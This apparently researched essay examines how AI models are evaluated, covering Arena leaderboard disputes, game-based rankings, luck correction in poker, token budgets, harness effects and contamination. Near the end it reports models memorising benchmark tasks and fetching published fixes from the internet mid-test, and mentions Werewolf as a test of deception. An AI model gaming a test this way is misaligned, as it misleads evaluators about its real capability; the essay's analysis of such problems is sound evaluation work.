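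Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because the best score is usually lucky. Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of the same model and each rating has a margin of error of 20 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, or about 5 points too high if the margin is 5 points.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Their simulations suggested much larger effects but were inconsistent. In one place Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

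LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It also pointed out that the margins of error on the identical copies' scores overlapped. It calculated that testing 50 versions inflates the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes steadily remove the excess. LMArena is probably right about how much luck raises the best score, but 11 points is still most of the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

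When the versions really differ, choosing the best one can produce a lasting gain. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models. But the gain is in winning votes, and a developer that can test 27 versions has a better chance of finding one that voters like. LMArena said any developer could submit as many versions as the site's system could handle, but Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

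The second complaint was about how the site's data was shared. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, and accused the paper of leaving many of them out. The two figures for open models are closer than they seem, because Singh and colleagues count another 8.9% separately for fully open-source models, which brings their total to 38.6%.

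To find out whether the data help, they trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena conversations. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o chose between each copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena share of training data | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
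| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at answering Arena prompts without gaining any general knowledge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment does not show how far the model would have risen on the real leaderboard. That is true, but the result still shows that training on past prompts can be worthwhile. About 7% of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

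The third complaint was that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters but listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of the remaining models, because the mix of prompts changes over time. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. A retired model keeps the results it earned on the older mix, and the formula still uses those results to rate its former opponents.

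Both sides had something at stake. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena has since become a business with annualised revenue of $100 million.

Arena has adopted some of the paper's recommendations. It now keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release, which removes most of the luck that enters a score when a developer picks its best version. But Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions, withdraw them and receive the conversations. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit developers to perhaps three versions at a time and to publish every score permanently.

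### Predicting the votes

Collecting votes takes days, and developers often want an answer sooner. *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a quick substitute that a team mostly from Google built to compare models inside the company. It combines short multiple-choice and true-or-false tests of factual knowledge, problem solving and sensitivity to social bias. The combined score correlated with Arena ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.77 for MMLU, which has about ten times as many questions.

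This evidence is weaker than it looks. Spangher and colleagues list 14 models, but their reported *p*-values imply that they used only about nine to calculate the 0.92 correlation and about 12 for the 0.77. With nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.98. Spangher and colleagues also tried several ways of combining the tests and kept the one that agreed best with Arena.

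Jinjie Ni and colleagues introduced MixEval in 2024 to match what people really ask. They collected user queries from the web and paired each with the most similar question in existing benchmarks, so that a program could mark the answers. They reported a correlation of 0.96 with Arena's ranking, for about 6% of the cost of running MMLU. However, they measured this on models that are now old, and a question with a fixed answer differs from an open-ended request even when both are about the same subject.

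AI judges can handle open-ended answers directly. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Evaluators can correct a judge by having people label a random sample of the same comparisons, one of the methods that Ling and colleagues review. The corrected result is

judge's result on all comparisons + (human result on the sample − judge's result on the sample)

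Suppose a judge prefers model A in 60% of 2,000 comparisons. On a sample of 200, the judge prefers A in 61% and people prefer it in 55%. The corrected figure is 60 + (55 − 61), or 54%.

The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it may save little human work. If the judge and the people disagree on 20% of comparisons, the margin of error is 6.2 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human labels alone. Having people label about 250 comparisons without the judge would give the same margin. If the judge and the people disagree on only 5%, the margin falls to about 3.7 points.

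Arena has its own substitute, AutoEval, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to July 2026. It uses a reward model, which is an AI model trained on millions of past votes to score answers. The new model answers prompts users have already sent, and the reward model compares its answers with those of other models. Arena converts the scores into votes and applies its usual formula, which produces a rating in under an hour. Arena labels the rating "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

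To test AutoEval, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. The rank correlation with human votes was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner more than 90% of the time when the two models were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. That is accurate enough to choose which of many versions to put to a full vote, but it would not settle the order of September's top ten, no two of which were more than 15 points apart.

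A high correlation can hide this weakness because correlation depends on how widely the models differ, as it does with benchmark scores. If a quick test's errors are typically 12 points, its correlation with the votes is 0.98 for models whose ratings vary by 60 points, but only 0.38 for leading models whose ratings vary by 5.

A test can also agree with votes without measuring the same thing. Spangher and colleagues' test contains no writing, and it probably tracks Arena because models that know more facts also tend to write better answers. That relationship could fail if a developer trained a model to please voters. A reward model instead matches voters too closely, because it learns whatever they like, including length and cheerfulness, and misses the errors they miss.

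AutoEval is a reasonable first way for a developer to find out which version customers will prefer, and human votes can settle the close cases. Agreement with Arena is a poor way to choose a quick test of capability, because the results of a test that runs the code or checks the dose may differ from the votes when it catches mistakes the voters missed.

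## Should quick tests replace games between AI systems?

The rules of a game determine who wins, so nobody has to vote. Evaluators can turn the wins and losses into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses for votes. But a ranking can take thousands of games, and some games are expensive to play. A quick test can replace games when the aim is a general score, but it is a poor substitute for finding out how well a model plans, bluffs or adapts against an opponent.

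### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament for eight language models. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes the tournament as a knockout with up to four games per match. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*.

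A short knockout is weak evidence of which model is best. If two models are equally good and never draw, one will still win a four-game match 4–0 one time in eight. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes a commentator who thought xAI's Grok 4 was by far the strongest player until the last day, when it blundered repeatedly and lost the final to o3. Many games also ended in forfeits for illegal moves. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* reports that only one match on the first day had more checkmates than forfeits.

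The organisers treated the knockout as an exhibition and based the official ranking on games between every pair of models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches per pair, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes the organisers as saying "40+". The models received the position as text and had no tools. The organisers estimated o3's strength at 1686 on the scale used for human players and Grok 4's at 1395, which means o3 should score about 84% against Grok 4. Forty games are more than enough to detect a gap that large, but between two equal models they leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on the win rate.

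In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out through conversation which players are secretly werewolves. Kelly (2026) explained in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that chess players can see everything on the board, while most real decisions depend on incomplete information. Poker tests how a model handles risk, and Werewolf tests whether it can deceive others and detect deception. At the time, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and Werewolf rankings.

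By November, the system had grown to ten games and 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Werewolf is not one of the ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 matches at a cost of $1.44 million. The costs per match below are the spending on each game divided by the number of matches played.

| Game | Most matches per pair | Average cost per match | Highest-rated model |
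|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 | $8.26 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Checkers | 40 | $6.08 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Four in a Row | 80 | $3.62 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Dots and Boxes | 40 | $7.10 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Lines of Action | 40 | $6.63 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Poker (100 hands) | 200 | $34.82 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Dark Hex | 40 | $0.78 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Bargaining | 80 | $0.56 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Word Association | 40 | $0.73 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
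| Coin Game | 40 | $2.29 | GPT-5.5 |

The first five are board games in which both players see everything. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. In Bargaining, they divide a pool of items without knowing what each item is worth to the other. In Word Association and the Coin Game, each team consists of two copies of the same model. Where moving first can matter, the models play again from the same starting conditions with their positions swapped.

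Plomecka and colleagues fit one set of ratings to all ten games and give each game equal weight, so poker's many matches don't dominate the result. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points (95% interval 416 to 432). Gemini 4 Argon has 361, Claude Fable 5.2 has 356 and GPT-6 Astra has 313. Carbon's total excludes poker, whose data stop in early October. Google runs the ranking and makes the two leading models, but it has published the code for the games and the harness, so outsiders can check how the matches work.

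### The case for games

Google argues in its launch article that games avoid two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks: a model may have memorised the answers, and the scores stop separating leading models once they are all near 100%. A game gets harder as the opponents improve, and it has a clear winner, unlike a contest decided by human preference.

These advantages depend on the game. Chess still separates the leaders well. Carbon is 188 points ahead of the next model, so it should score about 75% against that model. Checkers and Four in a Row have a lower ceiling because computer scientists have solved them. Perfect play in checkers always ends in a draw, and the first player can always win at Four in a Row. Two perfect players would therefore share the points equally at either game after swapping positions, and no later model could beat them overall.

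Memorisation is also less of a problem in games than in a fixed test, since two players soon reach a position that neither has seen. But a model can still learn general strategy from what people have written about a game, and they have written far more about chess than about Lines of Action.

The best argument for games is that the opponent responds. Plomecka and colleagues point out that a player has to choose actions over time, keep track of what has changed and recover from earlier mistakes. A fixed set of poker questions can test whether a model gets the odds right, but not whether it starts calling more bets after 50 hands against an opponent who bluffs too often.

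### The case against games

A rating only measures a model against the others in the pool, so if every model improved equally, the ratings would stay the same. Game Arena partly fixes this by holding the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant. Even so, GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 points to 284 between the first release of the ratings and November, as 16 models joined the pool and eight were retested in a new harness.

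Luck also makes games expensive. A weak poker player can win many hands with good cards, so Game Arena allows up to 200 matches of 100 hands for each pair of models. Playing all of them would cost about $7,100 per pair. Poker accounts for 72.5% of the total spending, although it is one of ten games.

A single rating can be misleading even with unlimited matches. Suppose A beats B in 75% of games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. All three get the same rating, so the rating formula wrongly predicts that every match is even. This could easily happen in poker if one model bluffs constantly, a second folds too often, and a third calls every bet.

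Combining different games creates a similar problem. Carbon has the highest overall rating, but it came last of 39 at Dots and Boxes, in which players draw lines to complete squares. Its rating in that game was 907 points below Claude Fable 5.2's, so it should lose more than 99% of their games. A result that extreme may come from a technical failure as well as weak play. Carbon used about 46,000 tokens per turn in this game, more than twice as many as any other model.

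The overall rating depends on which opponents a model plays most. Plomecka and colleagues simulated adding each model to the pool again, with fewer matches against much stronger or weaker opponents. The top three models each finished 61 to 71 points lower, although their ability at each game had not changed. That drop is about as large as Carbon's 63-point lead over second place.

Developers can also raise a system's skill at a particular game without making it more capable in general. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that enough training or built-in knowledge can produce almost any level of skill at a known task, so skill alone is weak evidence of how well a system would learn something new. Specialised chess programs, for example, beat every leading language model at chess but can do almost nothing else. If a developer trained a model on millions of games of Lines of Action,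 its rating would rise, but its ability to plan a software project might not.

### Do game results predict anything else?

Google says that planning and adapting in a game is similar to the thinking needed in science and business. That is plausible, but the similarity does not show how accurately a game rating predicts performance at work.

An AI system's results in one game can be a poor guide even to its results in another. Gemini 3.5 Flash came sixth of 39 at chess but last of 28 at poker. Claude Opus 4.6 came 38th at chess but 12th at poker. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, Opus 5 was better at most of the board games, while Sol won their poker matches 118 to 82.

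Game ratings also sometimes differ widely from general indexes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about ten points higher than GPT-5.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-5.5 is 57 points ahead in Game Arena, well beyond the margin of error. Opus 5.5 is one point behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index but 198 points behind in Game Arena, enough for Carbon to win about three-quarters of their games. The two kinds of test measure partly different things, and these comparisons cannot show which better predicts useful work.

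*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* takes a more careful approach. It uses about 38,000 matches, covering 57 models and 30 games, from TextArena, a collection of text-based games. The method estimates a model's ability to finish a game without timing out or repeatedly making invalid moves separately from its ability to win the games it finishes. It then uses these estimates to predict results on other tasks, such as mathematics problems.

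This separation would have been useful in the first chess tournament, where a model that always made legal moves could beat a better strategist. For appraising a new model, the important figure would be the error in predicting the scores of later models from skills estimated from games. A mathematics benchmark would still be a simpler way to measure mathematical ability than games.

### Playing fewer matches

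Game Arena already shortens its own tournaments. Each pair of models starts with the full allowance of matches, and the scheduler reduces it as the order of the two becomes clear. If *q* is its confidence that the leading model is really better, the share of the allowance that remains is

1 − ((*q* − 0.95)/0.05)³

for *q* above 0.95, and the whole allowance otherwise. At 98% confidence, 78% remains, and at 99% about half. A pair that has already played that many matches stops, but it can start again if later results reduce the confidence.

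The scheduler used 61.7% fewer matches than it would have if every pair had played its full allowance. This saving is slightly overstated because the software counted each team match four times when calculating confidence, but the scheduler still saved 61.9% in the eight games without teams. The savings come from lopsided pairs. Pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5% of their allowance, while pairs within 40 points used 95.6%.

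Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 matches. The scheduler needed 1,462 of those matches and always found the same top five as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of matches evenly over all pairs produced that top five only 54.5% of the time. They have not made this comparison for the other nine games.

Adding 16 new models to Game Arena still cost about $639,000, or $40,000 per model. Most further savings would have to come from playing fewer games or reducing the effect of luck.

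### Five games instead of 57

The Arcade Learning Environment is a set of 57 Atari video games that researchers have used since 2013 to test programs that learn by playing. In an older project, *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for five of these games that could predict a program's median score over all 57.

They collected published results for 62 programs and rescaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human reference score gets 100. They took logarithms because some programs scored thousands on this scale. They then fitted a weighted sum for every set of five games to predict the median score, and tested it on programs left out of the fitting. The search covered nearly four million sets and took about an hour on a 12-core computer.

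The five games that best predicted a program's median score across all the games were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Scores on these five typically predicted the true median to within about 10%, using less than a tenth of the computing needed to run every game. Name This Game alone gave an error of about 27%, compared with 39% for a set of seven games from a well-known earlier paper. The seven did worse because some of them, such as Pong, have a maximum score that most programs easily reach.

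Atari-5 is less reliable for comparing programs with similar scores. It estimated median scores of 215 for IQN and 225 for Rainbow DQN, when the true medians were 237 and 227. Both estimates were within 10%, but they put the two programs in the wrong order.

These scores are also a good example of skill gained through more training. Aitchison and colleagues note that the number of game frames used to train the best programs rose more than a thousandfold in five years. A score of 2,000 on the human scale is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a program would learn a new game.

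The same approach might work for Game Arena. The top six models in its overall ranking are also the top six at Word Association, which accounts for only 0.5% of the total spending. But such a match is easy to find after seeing the results, and the two rankings agree less further down. Claude Sonnet 5 came last of 37 at Word Association but 28th of 39 overall. An evaluator would have to choose a few games now and check them against the full ranking of models released later. Choosing the games by regression could be difficult because it requires results for many models on the same games. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could not apply the Atari-5 method to public benchmark scores for this reason.

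### Taking out the luck

Another way to shorten a game is to remove luck from the result. A method called AIVAT does this in poker by estimating the value of a position before and after each card. Its correction for one card is

corrected result = actual result + average value over all possible cards − value after the actual card

Suppose a position is worth 2 big blinds to a model on average before the last card (the big blind is a standard forced bet). The last card raises the value to 10, and the model wins 12. AIVAT subtracts the 8 big blinds of luck and records a win of 4. The corrections cancel out over many hands, so they favour neither player even if the estimated values are poor. Better estimates remove more of the luck. AIVAT can also correct for a player's own random choices if the evaluator knows how likely each one was.

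Correcting for luck can change the conclusion of a match. The poker program Pluribus finished one experiment with a loss, but a correction using the AIVAT method showed that it had played better than its professional opponents, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines the correction with a rule for stopping early. The rule widens the margin of error enough for an evaluator to check it after every hand. In the paper's simulation, stopping at the first favourable moment without such a rule found a difference in 61% of cases where none existed. AV-AIVAT also improves its estimates of card values during the match, but it corrects each hand using estimates based only on earlier hands. Otherwise an evaluator could adjust the values after seeing a result and make luck look like skill.

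The researchers tested the method on 71,439 poker hands played by 15 language-model set-ups against a fixed opponent. In the median case, measuring average winnings to within one big blind per hand took 74 times as many hands without the correction for luck as with it. Both measurements used the stopping rule, so the 74-fold difference comes from the correction.

It also depends on a margin of error that is accurate only when the number of hands is large. With a margin that is valid for any number of hands, the saving was a factor of only 1.37. This stricter margin has to allow for the largest result a hand could produce, *B*, even if results that large almost never occur. At 95% confidence, it is at least about 14.8*B* divided by the number of hands. If *B* is 200 big blinds, reducing the margin to one big blind takes at least 2,950 hands, however much luck AIVAT removes.

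One big blind per hand is also a wide margin. The poker program Libratus beat professionals by only 0.147 big blinds per hand, in a match of 120,000 hands that lasted 20 days. Detecting a margin that small takes roughly 46 times as many hands as detecting a margin of one big blind.

Even a much smaller saving would help Game Arena. If removing luck cut its poker costs by 90%, total spending would fall from $1.44 million to about $500,000. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because Game Arena already deals the same cards again with the players' positions swapped, which removes some of the luck.

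### Games against a fixed challenge

A model can also play alone or against opponents that never change. Its score then does not depend on which other models are in the pool, and evaluators can add a new model without making the others play again. But they cannot see how a model copes with an opponent that is also improving.

Epoch AI tests models on Slay the Spire, a single-player card game with adjustable difficulty. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest. Only months earlier, leading models could barely win. The harder settings leave room for improvement, but they will not get harder when models master them, as a strong opponent would.

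StarSkirmish gives a model one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, then tests the program mainly against human-written ones. GPT-6 Astra leads, but *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports that it wins only 7% of its games against three of the best human-written programs. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 are practically tied on StarSkirmish, although Argon is 135 points ahead in Game Arena. The two benchmarks probably differ because StarSkirmish tests programming as well as strategy. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents during the hour.

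ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure. It gives a model small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. Training on one known game should help less than it does in chess, although a developer could still train a model on many similar games. Such a test can be short if it has enough different games, but replaying one game many times would mostly measure whether the model can remember it.

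### What a quick test can replace

A quick test can replace games when the goal is a general score. Five well-chosen benchmarks predict a language model's other public scores to within about four points. Game Arena covers a narrow range of abilities, and half of its games are board games with no hidden information. Fifteen specialists and enthusiasts rated how much language ability each game requires on a scale from 0 to 5, and only Word Association scored above 1.2. An evaluator could reasonably spend $40,000 on something more useful than adding a game rating to a general index. Evidence that adding game ratings to benchmark scores improves predictions of real work would change this judgement.

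When models are close in ability, whether quick tests should replace games depends on what the ranking is for. A company choosing a model for programming should give the candidates the same programming tasks, and it may need nearly all of them. Ling and colleagues warn that early stopping saves little when models are close. Close models are also hard to separate with games. Forty matches between two models have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 160 rating points, but neighbouring models in the middle of Game Arena's table are at most 9 points apart. If the purpose is to rank models as players, an evaluator can shorten the tournament by skipping lopsided matches and removing luck, but a quick test of another kind cannot settle the order. A useful experiment would compare the cost of separating the same close pairs with games and with benchmarks.

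A quick test can only supplement games as a measure of strategic skill. It can check whether a model sees a forced win or calculates poker odds correctly, and a model that fails will probably play badly. Passing does not show that the model can mislead an opponent or change its plan when the opponent does something unexpected. Evaluators should use several games with different demands, since skill at chess is a poor predictor of skill at poker. Replacing games with a short test would be justified only if evaluators could use the test to predict match results in advance, for models stronger than those used to design the test.

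A rating against other models is not enough on its own to set a safety threshold, because if every model became much better at deceiving people, their Werewolf ratings might not change. A threshold needs a fixed reference, such as the same set of opponents or a group of people whose success at spotting lies is already known. A quick test can replace games when the danger is that a model knows how to make a weapon, because that knowledge does not depend on an opponent. When the danger involves someone who reacts, such as a fraud victim or a network defender, evaluators should supplement the quick test with interactive ones. They still need evidence on how win rates at Werewolf or poker relate to success at deceiving people outside the game.

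## What can make a quick result wrong?

Adding questions makes a result more precise but does not correct a mistake that affects every question in the same way. Suppose connection faults wipe out 6% of a model's answers and the harness marks the missing answers wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time will score about 75%, whether the test has 100 questions or 10,000. Quick tests are especially prone to such mistakes because an evaluator in a hurry may accept default settings and skip checks.

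### Stopping the model too soon

Evaluators can underestimate a model by limiting how many tokens it may use. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than usual and let each model submit new answers as it worked. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

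| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software work) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

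The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems, and the two large gains varied widely between models. The gains on software were small, but budgets still matter there, because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who saves money with a small budget would miss that improvement.

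A small token budget understates a model's capability even more on long tasks. The tokens a task needs rise roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that leading models complete 80% of the time from about two hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so a small budget also understates progress between generations.

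Evaluators can check for this without extra runs if they record how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task. The AISI researchers measure how fast the score is still rising at the end of the budget:

(score at full budget − score at half budget)/log₁₀ 2

The slope of the score is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. On a test of 50 tasks with one run each, a single task solved in the second half of the budget adds 2 percentage points. Doubling the tokens is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the slope is 2/0.301, or about 6.6. One late success is therefore enough to treat the score as a lower limit. Even with no late successes, the score might still rise with more tokens, because a test of 50 tasks could easily miss a small improvement.

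Some of the gains come from extra attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more answers after the first added 25 points with feedback on whether the answers were right, and 9 points without it. Even without feedback, the researchers counted a run as a success if any answer in it was right, including one the model later replaced. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The higher scores describe what a person could get from the model if they could recognise a correct answer.

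Better tools and prompts can raise a score as much as a larger budget can. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which developers kept the same model and improved the software around it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, changes to the prompts, the supporting software and the way the model checked its work raised one score from 52.8% to 66.5%. In another case, cutting the tools from 15 to two raised the success rate from 80% to 100%. People are more likely to publish large gains than small ones, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

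Prompts seem to matter less for simple questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one of OpenAI's open-weight models scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond when Epoch's staff varied the prompt and settings. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance could explain the spread.

An evaluator can quickly check a result by retrying ten randomly chosen failed tasks with the best set-up available. If a model failed 50 of 100 tasks and the better set-up solves three of the ten, the full score would probably rise from 50% to about 65% with that set-up. The evaluator should also rerun the same ten tasks with the old set-up, in case some of the new successes are luck.

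### Giving every model the same preparation

Extra training is a more thorough form of elicitation. Differences in training are one reason that rankings change from one benchmark to another. A model may lead on medical questions because its developer trained it on many such questions, although a rival would overtake it after a little of the same training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this advantage by training every model on the same examples before each test.

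One study ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after training them on each benchmark's own training questions. It measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before training and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

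A single factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before training and 86% afterwards, so some apparent differences in ability were differences in preparation. Such differences may also explain the second factor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found in public scores.

Training a separate copy of each model for every benchmark is slow. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt produced 1,464 trained models in their study, keeping the best of three training attempts for each. They argue that evaluators could then run fewer benchmarks, since a ranking on one would apply to others. That could save time for a company choosing a model to adapt. But many benchmarks have no training questions, and outside evaluators often cannot train commercial models. The study also covered only models released before 2025, with at most 14 billion parameters, on mostly multiple-choice questions.

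The study did find one useful shortcut. For models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the researchers measured how well each predicted the next piece of text in documents from 2025, which none had seen. The resulting ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the rankings after training, and required no training itself. A developer can use this to compare early versions of a model. The shortcut worked much less well for finished assistants, with an average τ of 0.51.

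### The harness and the connection

Changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points, but so can chance on a small test. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) separated the two effects by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, using three coding harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses and rerunning the same harness each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case.

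No harness was best for every model. Four of the models took a larger set of about 445 tasks, on which eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were within 5 points. But with Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the others on the hardest tasks. Testing two models in one harness may therefore favour the model that works better with it.

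Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and similarly capable models, the harness often matters more than the model. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models in the standard harness were within 5 points of each other. By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the range of differences between models was 5.2 times as wide as the range between harnesses. Both findings can be true, because the choice of model matters more when the candidates range from weak to strong, while the harness can change the ranking of a few leading models with similar scores.

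Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how far more tasks can help. They express the reliability of a ranking as a number from 0 to 1:

*M*/(*M* + *T*/*n* + *H*/*k* + *E*/(*nk*))

*M* is the variation in the models' general ability. *T* is the variation from models suiting some tasks better than others, and *H* is the variation from models suiting some harnesses better than others. *E* is the remaining variation. The test has *n* tasks, each run in *k* harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by *n* but does not change *H*/*k*.

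Suppose *M* = 4, *T* = 2, *H* = 2 and *E* = 3. With 50 tasks in one harness, the reliability is 0.66, and with unlimited tasks it is only 0.67. Running 25 tasks in each of two harnesses also takes 50 runs but raises the reliability to 0.78.

Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to 22 benchmarks. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with its harness, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. For rankings of the models alone, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, so the exact figures are uncertain. A buyer who will use the same system can rely on a test in one harness, but a claim about the model itself needs tests in at least two harnesses.

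The connection to the model can also cause errors. In Epoch AI's tests, some companies that host open-weight models returned empty answers, cut answers short or rejected requests. Service was noticeably worse for a newer model than for established ones, which is a particular problem for anyone testing a model in the week of its release. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points depending on whether the test used its own connection method or a standard one.

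Before testing a new model, the evaluator can run a few dozen questions on an older model whose score is well known. A result far below that score suggests a fault in the set-up. After testing the new model, the evaluator should count its missing and cut-off answers and request them again.

### Questions the model has already seen

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that all three models the company examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions never mentioned, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. If all 31 successes came from memory, they added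 6.2 points to its score.

A model can also look up the answer during the test. When Liu and Han first ran their experiment with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and disconnected the models from the internet.

Memorisation is especially likely to inflate scores on a short, widely known test. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its training data include the answers to 20 questions. Its expected score rises to 76% on a fixed test of 50 questions that includes those 20, but only to 60.8% on a benchmark of 1,000 that includes them. Drawing a new random sample from a large pool for each model removes most of the benefit of memorising a particular short test.

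Developers can also train towards a test without using its questions. The researcher shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that such training tends to teach a model the simplest way to raise its score. For example, models can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a benchmark meant to test image understanding, without seeing the images. A model that learns this shortcut will score higher without getting better at understanding images. An evaluator can look for shortcuts by removing the image or the question and checking whether the model still does well. Shash42 also suggests asking a coding agent to find exploits in the benchmark.

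Designers can also create false progress by how they choose hard questions. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the designers keep only the 300 it missed. The model starts at 0% on the new benchmark. If its successes were pure luck, an equally good model would score 70%. Real successes are only partly luck, so the jump would be smaller, but some of the early improvement would still not reflect greater capability.

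Fresh questions prevent memorisation because they did not exist when the model was trained. Private questions prevent it only while they stay private, and an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the questions to the developer. Neither kind stops a developer from training the model on similar questions.

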